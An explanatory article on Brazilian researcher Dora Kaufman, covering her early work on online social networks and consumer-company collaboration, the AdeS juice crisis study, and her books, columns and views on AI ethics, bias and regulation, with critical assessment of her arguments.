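# Dora Kaufman: academic career, books and commentary on artificial intelligence

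## Who is Dora Kaufman, and what did she do before she studied AI?

Dora Kaufman is a Brazilian academic who studies the ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), a private university. Brazilian readers are most likely to know her from the business press, as a columnist for the Globo group's business magazine *Época Negócios* and a contributor to the newspapers *O Globo* and *Valor Econômico*. She came to AI late, after a degree in economics, a long career in finance and marketing, and several years of research on online social networks.

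Dora Kaufman teaches in PUC-SP's graduate program in Technologies of Intelligence and Digital Design (TIDD), according to *Dora Kaufman*, a speaker biography from the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute. She earned her doctorate at the School of Communications and Arts of the University of São Paulo (ECA-USP). It included a "sandwich internship" in Paris, a literal translation of the Portuguese term for a period at a foreign university, after which a doctoral student returns home to finish the degree. She then did postdoctoral work at TIDD and at COPPE-UFRJ, the graduate engineering institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

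Readers also need two technical terms to follow her later work. Machine learning means building software by fitting a statistical model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. To make a spam filter this way, engineers collect thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, then run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. Generative AI is machine learning used to produce text, images, sound or code. In *Inteligência Artificial* (2025), a book of interviews by Rodrigues, Malheiro and colleagues, Kaufman explains that such systems extract patterns from very large collections of existing material, and that their output is new in the sense that it did not exist before.

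### Economics, banks and marketing agencies

The fullest account of her early career is *Dora Kaufman*, a page from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where she was once a visiting researcher. The page lists her first degree as a bachelor's in economics from "Pontifícia Universidade Católica" but doesn't name the city. Brazil has several Catholic universities of that name, including ones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, so which one she attended is unconfirmed. She then took an MBA at the Instituto Brasileiro de Mercado de Capitais (Brazilian Institute of Capital Markets), a business school.

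HIIG credits her with more than 30 years of professional experience in the market, including senior positions in investment banks and work as a partner and manager in marketing agencies. Its page doesn't list firms or dates, so it is unclear how much of this career overlapped with her graduate study. Her marketing experience seems to have carried over into her early research, which is largely about how people choose what to buy and how companies deal with customers who can reply publicly.

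### Who influences a choice made online?

In 2009 and 2010 Kaufman was a visiting researcher in the computer science department of New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. HIIG also lists her as a guest lecturer there in a graduate course, Information Science of Marketing, and an undergraduate introduction to social networking.

Kaufman completed her master's dissertation, *Processo de tomada de decisão no ciberespaço* ("The decision-making process in cyberspace"), in 2010 in PUC-SP's graduate program in communication and semiotics, supervised by Rogério da Costa. She studied how the internet changed the way individuals make decisions, focusing on two sources of influence. The first was other users. She proposed that virtual communities filter the large amount of information online, and that the information they pass on gains credibility because members trust one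 another. The second was the brands, institutions and corporations that wanted to steer users' decisions. They used what she called inducing tools, which were built on databases of users' registrations and activity. This is the part of her early work closest to her later subject, since software that uses records of past behavior to influence the next choice is now a standard application of machine learning.

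Kaufman observed the routes that Facebook offered its users. She called the choice of Facebook arbitrary in principle but representative in practice, because it was the largest virtual community in the world and its Brazilian users were concentrated among "innovators" and "early adopters", the sociologist Everett Rogers's terms for the first people to take up something new. The case therefore covered early users rather than a cross-section. The leading network in Brazil at the time was Orkut, a Google service that has since closed.

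She drew on the theories of Mark Granovetter, an American sociologist of social networks, and Thomas Valente, who studies how innovations spread, and asked whether their pre-internet ideas still held online. She used Michel Foucault's analysis of "human capital" as economic background. The abstract describes these aims but gives no conclusion, though she did reach one in a journal article on the same theories, published two years later.

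That article is *A força dos “laços fracos” de Mark Granovetter no ambiente do ciberespaço* (2012), which appeared in the PUC-SP journal *Galáxia*. Granovetter distinguishes strong ties, the close relationships with family and friends, from weak ties, the looser ones with acquaintances. People joined by strong ties tend to know the same things, so news and new ideas usually arrive through weak ties, which connect separate groups of people. A society with few of these connections is fragmented, and innovations spread through it slowly.

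Kaufman used Valente to separate hearing about an innovation from adopting it. People generally hear about an innovation through weak ties, but before adopting it they want the endorsement of someone they trust, so they turn to strong ties. She also used the idea of a threshold, which in Granovetter's 1978 model is the number or share of other people who must act before a given person joins in. Kaufman used the word more loosely, to mean the point at which a stimulus becomes intense enough to have an effect, with strong ties making the stimulus stronger.

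She then applied this to social media. A member of a large network might have more than a thousand "friends" and no visible interaction with most of them. Kaufman called the result a "collection of profiles", a bond that requires no intimacy, reciprocity or even trust. She argued that such bonds still work as weak ties because people share references and experiences through them, while continuing to make important decisions through close relationships. She sided with the sociologist Barry Wellman in the dispute over whether the internet was eroding social life. Wellman held that online contact adds to meetings and telephone calls rather than replacing them. Kaufman concluded that Granovetter's ideas remained valid online, on a different scale and with more complexity.

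The article makes a theoretical argument with little empirical support. Kaufman cited a market research firm's finding that 67% of women used the internet as a source of information on products and services, and a Forrester Research survey in which 30% of online community members said they took part because the communities helped them decide what they preferred. Both figures suggest that people consult others online, but neither separates close friends from distant acquaintances, the distinction the theory is about.

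There is also a hopeful argument near the end that more connections bring more information, which probably includes more good information, and that good information lowers the risk of a decision. This holds only if the filters work. Kaufman later gave more weight to the opposite possibility, warning in her interview with Rodrigues and colleagues that the spread of false text, images and video could leave citizens unable to tell what is true.

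### What companies did when consumers could answer back

In 2012 and 2013 Kaufman shifted her focus from individuals to companies. She led a study called "Collaborative Digital Architectures" at Atopos, an ECA-USP research center on digital networks and their implications for society. Seven companies supported the study: Google, the bank Itaú, the retailer Magazine Luiza, the publisher Grupo Abril, the packaging maker Tetra Pak, the credit bureau Serasa Experian and the construction company Tecnisa.

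*Consumer-Company Networks* (Kaufman, 2013) started from the premise that consumers had won the right to choose among products in the industrial economy and were now demanding a part in developing them. Companies went online with what she called "analogical thinking", wanting to spread a brand message and keep control of it. The study aimed to establish how far Brazilian companies had taken up collaboration with consumers, and to produce a typology of that collaboration.

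Kaufman described the research design in *Could we universalize the Brazilian market experiences?* (2015), a post on the blog of the Berlin institute HIIG. The team first searched the newspaper *Valor Econômico* for combinations of words such as "internet", "collaboration" and "consumer", and kept the companies whose technology allowed some interaction with customers. Researchers then spent time on those companies' platforms and followed their social media accounts for six months. Finally, they interviewed the managers in charge face to face, partly to find out how much the finished project differed from the original plan.

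Kaufman reported that the team found no attempt to create a lasting collaborative system among 45 companies, only pilots and one-off projects. The corporate websites were similar and mainly commercial, and they let the brand communicate with users but did not let users communicate with each other. On social networks, the companies broadcast messages, received more "likes" than comments, and answered complaints with standard replies or an invitation to continue in private. The team chose its sample by searching newspapers for "collaboration", which should favor the companies most active in it. This makes the findings more telling, but it also means the study cannot show how common collaboration was in Brazilian business as a whole.

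The best case was the Fiat Mio, a concept car that Fiat's Brazilian subsidiary designed with suggestions from the public. Over 15 months, the project drew more than 17,000 subscribers from some 160 countries and over 11,000 ideas. Fiat showed the finished model at the 2010 São Paulo motor show. Kaufman noted that participants stayed on topic and raised serious concerns about mobility, sustainability and pollution. Her figures measure participation, not how many of the ideas ended up in the car. A concept car is also fairly safe to open to the public, since nobody has to mass-produce it.

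Her other example was Magazine Você, a Facebook sales channel of Magazine Luiza. She reported that it was the retailer's fastest-growing channel and had helped the brand's image. This case needs more caution because Magazine Luiza was one of the study's seven backers and Kaufman's slides contain no sales figures. It also doesn't clearly fit her own definition of a collaborative network, which requires a company to involve outsiders in developing a product, service or process. In Magazine Você, she instead highlighted an exchange of information between vendors.

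From these few cases Kaufman drew a first typology, which she offered as provisional. It places a project on four scales.

| What the scale measures | Closed | Intermediate | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company mediates | Centralized, interventionist | Decentralized, in dialogue | Distributed, neutral |
| Transparency of aims and process | Controlled | Partial | Transparent or symmetric |
| Staff connected to the outside network | Part of the lead department | The whole lead department | Other departments as well |
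| Interaction between users | No collaboration | Mediated collaboration | Direct collaboration |

The interviews suggested why so few projects got far along these scales. Managers were keen on collaboration, but the platforms they built had no clear rules and little connection to the company's operations or culture. Production lines could not adapt to outside requests, managing a platform was complicated, and companies had no legal framework to protect them from the risks. Above all, as Kaufman wrote for HIIG, companies did not know how to be transparent while staying competitive.

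She and Erick Roza published the full results as a book, *Empresas e consumidores em rede: um estudo das práticas colaborativas no Brasil* ("Companies and consumers in a network: a study of collaborative practices in Brazil"). The São Paulo publisher Annablume released it in 2013, according to the references in HIIG's edition of her post.

### The AdeS juice crisis

The gap between what executives said they wanted and what their companies did led Kaufman to a second study. She hypothesized that the companies themselves were the obstacle, because they run on control and digital networks disperse it, and that this conflict would be sharpest in a crisis. She tested the idea on one of the largest crises in Brazilian consumer goods, the March 2013 contamination of AdeS apple juice. It damaged confidence in the brand, which belonged to Unilever, the country's biggest advertiser.

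Kaufman used controversy mapping, a technique the French sociologist Bruno Latour developed in the 1990s to study unsettled public disputes. The researcher traces who takes part, whom they cite and which alliances form. For HIIG, she listed her materials: documents and web records, interviews with a Unilever executive, reports from the company's agencies, posts on the AdeS Facebook page sorted by content, and a purchased dataset of about 35,000 tweets from March 14 to April 1, 2013. She used Gephi, a network-drawing program, to turn the tweets into maps of who was prominent.

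The maps had two main clusters. One formed around the established press, with the newspapers *O Estado de S. Paulo* and *O Globo* at its center, and the other around accounts that joked about the affair. AdeS's official profile appeared on the maps through only one tweet, although the crisis was among the top trending subjects in Brazil. On Facebook, Unilever posted formal announcements and invited customers to contact it individually, tripling its call center capacity at the peak. Kaufman interpreted this as a strategy of following the law, which produced bureaucratic messages that nobody wanted to share.

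In a post for HIIG, Kaufman described the clash between companies and networks as permanent, not just a result of poor preparation. Other authors, she wrote, usually treat it as a phase that companies will outgrow. She argued that control has been part of the company since the first Industrial Revolution and has survived every later loosening of its structure, so the company "as we know it" is not ready to live with networks.

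The evidence shows only that one large company said very little on Twitter during one crisis. Legal caution would explain much of that silence, since a manufacturer facing a contamination case has good reason to be careful about what it says, whatever its culture. Kaufman argued that Unilever's size, reputation and advertising budget made the case generalizable, but those features also make it unusual. She acknowledged that the maps do not record a dispute between the brand and its consumers, because AdeS hardly took part. The method therefore reveals little about how such a dispute unfolds.

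### The doctorate, Paris and Berlin

Kaufman was a doctoral student at ECA-USP throughout this work. The author's note to her 2012 article already describes her as one, and she still signed herself a PhD candidate in her 2013 slides, so she must have finished later. HIIG calls the degree a PhD in "communication sciences" and the Wilson Center calls it a PhD in "digital media", but both mention the University of São Paulo and a research stay at Université Paris-Sorbonne (Paris IV), so they are almost certainly describing the same doctorate.

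The thesis's title, year and supervisor are unconfirmed. The AdeS study seems most likely to be its main empirical research, given the timing and the amount of theory around the study, but Kaufman does not identify it as the thesis in her account of the research.

HIIG describes her at this stage as a researcher at Atopos and a teacher on a graduate course in the economy of the digital age at FAAP, a private institution in São Paulo. In Berlin, she was with the institute's research group on internet-enabled innovation. The dates of her stay are also unconfirmed, though HIIG published the blog post on Unilever in May 2015.

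## How did her research turn to AI, and what does she do at PUC-SP?

Kaufman moved from digital networks to AI at some point between 2015 and early 2018. These dates come from short biographical notes, and her reasons for the move are unconfirmed. She didn't talk about her own path in her interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, although it appeared in InterLocuções, a series about researchers' careers. The interviewers asked about regulation, bias, creativity and democracy.

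Kaufman's HIIG biography, apparently from around the time of her stay in Berlin, describes her as a specialist in digital networks and doesn't mention AI or any postdoctoral work. In 2018 she edited an AI issue of TIDD's journal, TECCOGS. Her author's note there dates the Berlin visit to 2015, mentions an AI study group she belonged to at the University of São Paulo, and lists the COPPE-UFRJ postdoc as finished and the TIDD one as still under way. She therefore probably did the COPPE postdoc between 2015 and early 2018. The production engineering program hosted her there, according to her biography in Sayad's *Inteligência artificial e pensamento crítico*, a 2023 book that began as research she supervised. The subjects and supervisors of both postdocs are unconfirmed.

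Her editorial for the journal suggests one reason for the change. She attributed AI's new visibility to deep learning, which made the data from people's digital interactions useful. She had studied those interactions for almost a decade, so her move to AI was in a sense a continuation of that work. She also knew Davi Geiger, a computer scientist at New York University's Courant Institute, where she had been a visiting researcher. She interviewed him for the issue, and her own article in it, *Deep learning* (2018), credits him with technical material that he gave her directly. They may well have met in New York, but that is a guess.

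Her questions to Geiger cover much of what she has written about since: opaque systems, inherited prejudice, and legislators who know too little about technology and can't keep up with it. In one rather leading question, she asked him to explain what algorithms are and why they are not to blame for invasions of privacy. Geiger called algorithms simple statistical techniques, but said the problem also includes who gets access to data and what they do with it. On opacity, he replied that nobody knows exactly what people learn either, and that careful testing is the way to check both people and machines.

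*Deep learning* is an explanatory article with no original data. Kaufman wanted the issue to give researchers, especially in the social sciences and humanities, a basic understanding of AI. Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before and passes a result to the next. Engineers train the network much like the spam filter described earlier, using backpropagation to adjust the strength of the connections. As Kaufman put it, the question changes from "what are the features of a cat?" to "is this image similar to one I have seen before?" In image recognition, the first layers detect edges and corners, the middle layers detect shapes, and the last layers interpret the whole picture.

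She attributed the rise of deep learning to more data, more computing power and better algorithms, but discussed only the data and the algorithms, noting that computing power belongs to the exact sciences. This is consistent with her role in the field, as she explains the technology and studies its effects but does not build it.

### Computing and semiotics at TIDD

TIDD belongs to PUC-SP's Faculty of Science and Technology, but many of its people come from the humanities. Lucia Santaella, Kaufman's frequent co-author, has a doctorate in literary theory and also teaches in the communication and semiotics program, where Kaufman earned her master's degree. Semiotics is the study of signs and how they acquire meaning. Santaella and Winfried Nöth were the scientific directors of TECCOGS when Kaufman edited her issue.

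In that issue, for example, Fabio Cozman, a professor at the University of São Paulo's engineering school, wrote about utopias and dystopias of AI. Researchers on an IBM project in Brazil used semiotics to examine explainability, or how far people can find out why an AI system gave a particular output. Midierson Maia, a computer scientist, drew on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to ask whether a machine can desire.

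In *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano*, Santaella and Kaufman (2024) apply semiotics to generative AI. They describe an image generator as performing an automatic "intersemiotic translation" because it converts a message from written language into pictures, which are a different system of signs. They also use the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of perception to explain why fake photographs are so effective. On this view, seeing always comes with a judgment about what is there, and people cannot doubt that judgment until something makes them suspicious, which a convincing fake does not do.

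The technical half of the article is weaker. It wrongly presents training on dialogue as the distinguishing feature of the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. The distinguishing feature is attention, a mechanism with which the network weighs each piece of a text against the others. Developers can train a Transformer on almost any kind of text, and they also use the design for images and sound.

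### Teaching and supervision

Kaufman went from postdoctoral researcher to professor at TIDD after 2018, but the exact date of her appointment and her course titles are unconfirmed. The Brazilian think tank CEBRI lists her research interests as the effects of AI on the economy, business models, communication, social life and work, and the problems of regulating it. At least some of her supervision falls under a research line called "Artificial Intelligence and Management", though both examples given here concern education.

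In his master's dissertation, *Aproximações possíveis (e necessárias) entre Inteligência Artificial e Escola*, Zylbersztajn (2023) asked why schools should adopt AI when so much useful educational software works without it. He had taught since the late 1970s, had trained in Logo, a programming language for children, and was running digital education at a São Paulo school with about 3,000 students. He analyzed documents and recent studies, explained the main machine learning models, examined educational applications as case studies, and reviewed some fifty years of technology in Brazilian schools.

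Zylbersztajn's main worry is standardization. In one chapter title, he complains of "a lot of Skinner and not much Papert". The psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted teaching machines that drill students, while Seymour Papert wanted children to program computers themselves. Zylbersztajn would rather have AI as an assistant that learns alongside teachers and students than as a ready-made instructor. His case studies include programs such as Betty's Brain, in which the software acts as the learner.

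The other example is Alexandre Le Voci Sayad's master's research, which the Instituto Palavra Aberta, a media education organization, published as a book in 2023. Sayad asked how AI's growing presence in everyday life affects the development of critical thinking. He traced the concept through the Frankfurt School and the American philosopher John Dewey, then compared it with AI ethics literature, education guidelines from Brazil and UNESCO, and Brazilian surveys of technology use by children and schools. The dissertation received the top mark and an honorable mention.

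Sayad's research is documentary, like Zylbersztajn's. He used existing survey results but ran no study of his own on whether students who use AI think less critically, so his book clarifies the question more than it answers it. He also took much of his account of how AI works from the writing of Kaufman, his supervisor, which is normal for a student but means his account isn't very independent of hers.

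Both projects fit the call she made in her interview with Rodrigues and colleagues for "AI literacy" campaigns to teach the public how the technology works and what harm it can do. She pointed out that this is already a legal duty in some places, citing the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide or use AI systems to make sure their staff know enough about them, and Beijing's decision to require at least eight hours of AI education a year in its schools from September 2025.

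### Are the algorithms to blame?

*O papel dos algoritmos de inteligência artificial nas redes sociais* (Kaufman and Santaella, 2020) is the paper that best connects Kaufman's earlier research with her work on AI. They wrote it after Brazil's 2018 election, when false news on social networks had become a national concern and many people blamed the algorithms. They examined what those algorithms actually do, using Facebook's News Feed as their case.

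The method was conceptual, combining a general account of deep learning with Facebook's own description of its ranking system. According to that description, the system gathers the posts available to a user, estimates how relevant each one is, and filters them further by details such as the user's age, location and interests. Recent posts get priority, and posts that nobody reacts to gradually disappear. Actions that take more effort count more, so a comment counts more than a click and a "love" reaction more than a "like".

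Kaufman and Santaella concluded that there was no empirical evidence of ideology in the filtering. The system was "neutral" except in its commercial purpose, which was to please users, keep them active and collect more data. They considered its workings relatively transparent, because Facebook published so much about them, and noted that users could change some settings. They argued that personalization is less individual than it sounds, since the software predicts what one person wants from the behavior of many similar people. They thought people's difficulty in changing their minds was more to blame than the algorithm.

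The point about similar users is good and easy to miss, but the conclusion about ideology is much less secure. A company's description of its own product is poor evidence that the product is neutral, and the authors had no data on what users actually saw. Their own account also contains the main objection. They say that false stories are shared more than honest ones and that the feed rewards interaction, so a system with no political aim could still spread political falsehoods. They conceded that their position might seem optimistic, and defended it as a way to avoid premature dystopias.

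By 2025 Kaufman sounded much more critical of technology companies than when she had called Facebook's filtering relatively transparent. She told Rodrigues and colleagues that AI, like any technology, is not neutral, because private companies design it around values that serve their own interests. She said that firms use intellectual property law to keep their algorithms opaque, and she described the large American technology companies as the main "adversaries" of the state when it tries to regulate. This isn't a complete reversal, since the 2020 paper also acknowledged the commercial motive and the concentration of power.

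She has also been skeptical of the lists of ethical principles that companies and governments publish. *Inteligencia Artificial y desafíos éticos* argues that general principles have limited use because they do not translate into good practice for the people who build and use AI, and that some, such as justice and dignity, are not universal. The abstract presents this as a conceptual argument, without data.

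In the interview, she said bias can enter a system through the choice of variables, the collection of data, the design of the model, and the labels people attach to the examples. One of her examples was Amazon's automated screening of job applicants, which learned to favor men from ten years of mostly male résumés. In another, auditors of a Microsoft system for classifying gender found an error rate of 20.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. A commitment to "fairness" would not tell an engineer which of those stages to inspect, but it does give people grounds for calling the result wrong, so the principles may be more useful than she allows. She recommended human supervision at every stage and admitted that there is still no consistent benchmark for comparing methods of reducing bias.

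### A fourth wound to human pride?

In their 2024 article for the journal *MATRIZes*, Santaella and Kaufman turn from what AI does to why it upsets people. They start from a short essay that Sigmund Freud wrote for general readers in 1917. Freud held that everyone keeps some love for themselves, which he called narcissism, and that science had dealt humanity's self-love three blows:

- The cosmological blow came from Copernicus, who removed the Earth from the center of the universe.
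- The biological blow came from Darwin, who showed that humans descend from other animals.
- The psychological blow came from psychoanalysis itself. Freud argued that much of the mind is unconscious, so people are not masters even in their own heads.

The idea of a fourth item is older than ChatGPT. The historian Bruce Mazlish published *The Fourth Discontinuity* in 1993, building on the psychologist Jerome Bruner. Bruner thought each of Freud's blows closed a false gap, one between the Earth and the rest of the cosmos, one between humans and animals, and one between people and the unknown part of themselves. Mazlish added the gap between humans and machines, which he considered equally false because humans developed together with their tools.

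Santaella and Kaufman argue that generative AI turns this into a wound because it has entered language, especially conversation, which people had regarded as theirs alone. That would explain why ChatGPT caused a much bigger stir than the image generators released earlier in 2022, since everybody talks, while pictures mostly concern artists and designers. Santaella and Kaufman also describe how people protect their pride by insisting that a program works only because humans made it, or by declaring that AI is not really intelligent, usually without saying what intelligence is.

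The comparison with Freud is reasonable as psychology. He thought resistance to psychoanalysis was emotional rather than intellectual, and the paper likewise attributes the wound to a feeling of having been equaled. But Copernicus and Darwin hurt because they were right. By the paper's own account, ChatGPT recombines text that humans wrote, has no common sense from lived experience, and does nothing until someone uses it. A reader could accept all of this and still believe that only humans understand what they say. If that description is right, this wound should heal once people learn how the system works, unlike the other three wounds.

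Progress since then has arguably made their hypothesis stronger than their argument for it. Some of the weaknesses they cite come from tests of GPT-3, a 2020 model that failed at arithmetic with large numbers and at a question about how many feet fit in a shoe. Current models do both easily. In her 2025 interview, Kaufman called mathematics a decisive test of what language models can do and dismissed the idea that AI with human-level cognition was close. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so that test no longer supports her view. Her separate objection, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, was that finding patterns in data is not the same as understanding causes.

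The argument also changes subject as it moves from Mazlish to ChatGPT. Mazlish claims that humans and tools are continuous, since tools are part of what made humans human. The wound that Santaella and Kaufman describe comes from rivalry with a machine that seems to match its makers. Someone could easily accept Mazlish's claim and still resent such a machine.

Their account of denial also applies to Kaufman, which is a further difficulty. Sayad cites her 2021 column, whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor artificial". In her preface to his book, she left open whether ChatGPT could be creative, saying that the answer depends on the dictionary. Two years later she told Rodrigues and colleagues that real innovation and the giving of meaning and value remain exclusive to human beings. The 2024 article treats a very similar claim as a defense of wounded pride.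 Kaufman may have been defending her own pride, but it seems much more likely that people can have good reasons for denying that AI is intelligent or creative. If so, such denials are weak evidence of wounded pride.

The article also mentions simpler explanations for the public reaction, such as fear for jobs, artists' anger at the unauthorized use of their work, and fake images of the Pope and Donald Trump. Santaella and Kaufman offer their idea as a hypothesis, and they have no survey or interviews to separate hurt pride from these practical worries. Researchers could start by asking people whose work and income AI does not threaten whether ChatGPT still bothers them.

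## What do her books and her Época Negócios column say about AI?

Kaufman has done much of her writing for non-academic readers in her *Época Negócios* column, which also supplied the material for one of her two books on AI. Natubrazil, an online shop that sells the book, describes it as a collection of her articles in the magazine from June 2019 to April 2022. A shop's blurb is weak evidence, but one chapter has the same title as the 2021 column that Sayad cites, so at least that piece began as a column. If the blurb is right, the column started by June 2019. It seems to have continued well after the book, since Kaufman is still listed as a columnist in the byline of an article she wrote on leadership, apparently from June 2026.

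The book contains 70 pieces, most of them three or four printed pages long. That is an average of two a month over those 35 months, and she may have written others that she left out. Judging by the titles, she often started from something her readers might have just seen or read, such as the documentaries *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma*, George Orwell's *1984*, or Lina Khan's appointment as head of the US Federal Trade Commission. The magazine's subject suggests that the column's readers were managers and professionals, but this is unconfirmed.

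### The two books

*A inteligência artificial irá suplantar a inteligência humana?* is apparently the earlier book, since the Wilson Center lists it first. Its year, its publisher and Kaufman's answer to the title question are unconfirmed. The Wilson Center translates the title as "Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Human Intelligence?", but *suplantar* can also mean "supplant", which would make the question whether AI will replace human intelligence, not whether it will outperform it.

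Her later writing suggests that she would answer no to both versions. In the title of one column, she describes technology as advancing quickly but "still far from the human condition". In another, she contradicts the scientist James Lovelock, who predicted in his book *Novacene* that electronic beings far more intelligent than humans would emerge from AI. In 2025 she told Rodrigues and colleagues that people should treat AI systems as partners of human experts rather than independent decision-makers.

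Autêntica, a publisher in Belo Horizonte, released Kaufman's *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* ("Demystifying artificial intelligence") in 2022. A review had appeared by August 22 of that year, so the book's statements about what AI could do predate the release of ChatGPT that November. Fabio Gagliardi Cozman wrote the preface and Davi Geiger the afterword. Both had contributed to the AI issue of TECCOGS that Kaufman edited in 2018.

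The book has twelve parts, with these translated titles:

| Part | Pieces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and logic of AI | 7 | "Are machines intelligent?" |
| AI and the job market | 6 | "How to avoid the class of 'unemployables'?" |
| Justice and ethics in AI | 8 | "Can artificial intelligence algorithms be ethical?" |
| AI and the problem of bias | 5 | "Ethics by design in the development of technologies" |
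| The data economy and the power of big tech | 8 | "'Platform State': the power of the big techs" |
| Regulatory initiatives | 6 | "European proposal for regulating artificial intelligence: preliminary impressions" |
| AI and health | 4 | "Internet of bodies: the human body as a technological platform" |
| AI against Covid-19 | 6 | "Digital epidemiology in the fight against Covid-19" |
| AI and the climate | 3 | "The future is digital green" |
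| AI and culture | 2 | "Can you make art with artificial intelligence?" |
| Human-machine interaction | 9 | "Are we addicted to technology or just in transition to the future?" |
| Thinking about the future | 6 | "Overvaluation and demonization of artificial intelligence" |

The book devotes one part to Covid-19 and only two pieces to culture, which reflects when it was written. Creativity became one of her main subjects after generative AI arrived.

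Several titles state a position but not her reasons for it. She explains those most fully in the 2025 interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, but that was three years after the book, and she may have argued differently in the original columns.

### Is AI only statistics?

Kaufman ended the Covid-19 part with a piece called "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics". According to *AI, human skills and the "feared" ethics*, a review of the book by Magalhães (2025), Kaufman holds that AI has no intelligence of its own, only an advanced statistical ability to identify patterns and optimize processes.

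The column that Sayad cites, "Artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor artificial", appears in the climate part. The researcher Kate Crawford made nearly the same statement in *Atlas of AI* (2021), meaning partly that AI depends on minerals, energy and human labor. Kaufman probably meant something similar, since she placed the column next to one about algorithms' energy use and carbon emissions.

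In the interview, she accepted that neural networks are good at recognizing patterns but denied that they can emulate human reasoning. People search for solutions, form hypotheses, imagine scenarios, and consider causes and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). She took an example from Judea Pearl. Medical records can show that patients who took a drug recovered faster than those who did not, but they can't show why. The drug may have worked, or the patients who received it may have been healthier to begin with. The records also can't show whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug.

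Pearl is right about the records, but a doctor with only those records couldn't identify the cause either, because the limit comes from the data. A person would also need an experiment or some knowledge of how the drug works, so the question is whether an AI system can use those too. Calling the system statistical doesn't answer that, because the word describes how engineers built it, not what it can do.

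Her point about search was also out of date. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. A neural network alone may not search, but engineers can build it into a system that does. The outcome of the mathematical test she proposed in 2025 has since contradicted her view as well.

Kaufman partly answered the evidence from tests when she discussed DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. She cautioned that standardized tests don't always reflect performance in the real world, where bias, ethics and legal compliance matter. This is a fair warning about deploying a product, but it doesn't show that the model cannot reason. In a later article, she argued that progress toward causal understanding would make explainability, regulation and governance more important. This position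 is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI remaining weak.

### Can there be an ethics of AI?

Kaufman titled another piece "Ethics is an object of human action, there is no ethics of artificial intelligence". This fits her view of AI as statistics, because if a system has no intentions, only the people who build, sell and use it can behave well or badly.

Sérgio Amadeu, a Brazilian political scientist whom Rodrigues and colleagues interviewed for the same volume, made a similar argument. He repeated an Indigenous leader's remark that nobody demands ethical behavior from a microwave when it burns their food. Amadeu said that people have no illusions about a microwave, and that they should direct their ethical demands at those who develop, market and use AI.

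But a microwave does roughly what its manufacturer planned. Ivar Hartmann, a professor, told an April 2022 hearing on AI regulation that unpredictability is inherent in AI systems, according to the Brazilian Senate's transcript. Developers design these systems to make decisions that nobody can perfectly foresee. When one of them causes harm, there may be no person who chose or expected that result, so saying that ethics belongs to humans doesn't settle which human should answer for it.

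Hartmann's solution is compatible with Kaufman's position. He wanted the law to regulate how companies build and operate AI, without requiring them to guarantee particular results. A court could then penalize a company for careless testing even if nobody had predicted the specific error.

By 2025 Kaufman was herself using the term "AI ethics", in quotation marks, for the work of identifying and reducing risks. There is little contradiction in this, because "AI ethics" can mean human duties concerning AI, just as "medical ethics" means human duties in medicine. Her title is persuasive as a warning against blaming the machine, but it doesn't rule out the field of study.

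It is also less helpful for a system that takes many steps without a person approving each one. The system's developers have to decide in advance what it should refuse to do and when it should stop and ask. Kaufman would point out that the developers are human, but the rules they write look a lot like ethics for a machine.

### Who should regulate AI?

The part on regulation ends with "Self-regulation has failed: it is up to the public authorities to regulate AI". In the interview, Kaufman's main reason for this view was the conflict between companies' interests and society's. She added that technology companies have gradually taken over functions of the state, although nobody elected their leaders to govern the digital world.

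She also said that 75% of the lobbyists large technology companies hired in 2019 came from government or political jobs. This hiring helps explain why the companies have so much influence over policy, but it also raises doubts about her solution, government regulation. If companies can hire the officials who write the rules, regulation may fail for some of the same reasons as self-regulation.

Kaufman herself discussed another difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, but by then it is hard to control. A government may therefore regulate the wrong thing if it acts early, or be too late if it waits. Kaufman also acknowledged that enforcement is expensive and that the state depends on the big technology companies for essential services.

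In reply, she called for flexible regulation, qualified and diverse staff, and close cooperation between universities, civil society, industry associations and public authorities. She wanted state strategies that would outlast any single government. These are sensible aims, but she didn't say who should have the power to inspect or punish companies.

Hartmann was more specific in 2022, proposing an independent AI agency, periodic reports from companies on how they use AI, and advance licensing in some sectors, most clearly self-driving vehicles. He thought Brazilian regulation was already late because researchers had documented violations of fundamental rights. He also thought a law of principles alone would not protect people. But he opposed applying the precautionary principle, under which authorities restrict a technology before it is proven harmful, because he believed it would restrict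 companies unpredictably and disproportionately.

The state may also use the technology it is supposed to control. Hartmann cited research on Latin American countries where public bodies treated the public-security exemptions in data protection laws as permission to use facial recognition. Kaufman recognized the general danger in two of her column titles. She described China as having ethics for data and AI while leaving unrestricted decision-making power to the government, and she warned that digital surveillance against the coronavirus threatened privacy and freedom. Neither title indicates how she would restrain a democratic government that wanted the same tools.

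Amadeu supported regulating the platforms but objected that this would leave Brazil dependent on foreign companies for its infrastructure. He suggested that universities start by building their own shared data centers. He also criticized Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate approved in December 2024, for doing too little about mass surveillance. Kaufman had mentioned the bill mainly for its requirement that organizations train the people who operate and use AI systems.

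She partly shared Amadeu's wish for a more active state. She cited an article by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti, who argued that governments should shape the AI market instead of only reacting to the excesses of big companies. On this view, failed self-regulation is just part of the problem, because a regulator that only punished violations would still let companies decide how the technology develops.

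### Overvalued, demonized and sometimes dangerous

The title "Overvaluation and demonization of artificial intelligence" probably best describes the book as a whole. Magalhães writes that Kaufman rebuts exaggerated fears. Her Covid-19 columns suggest that she treated enthusiasm the same way, since one was about AI's leading role against the disease and another was about its limitations.

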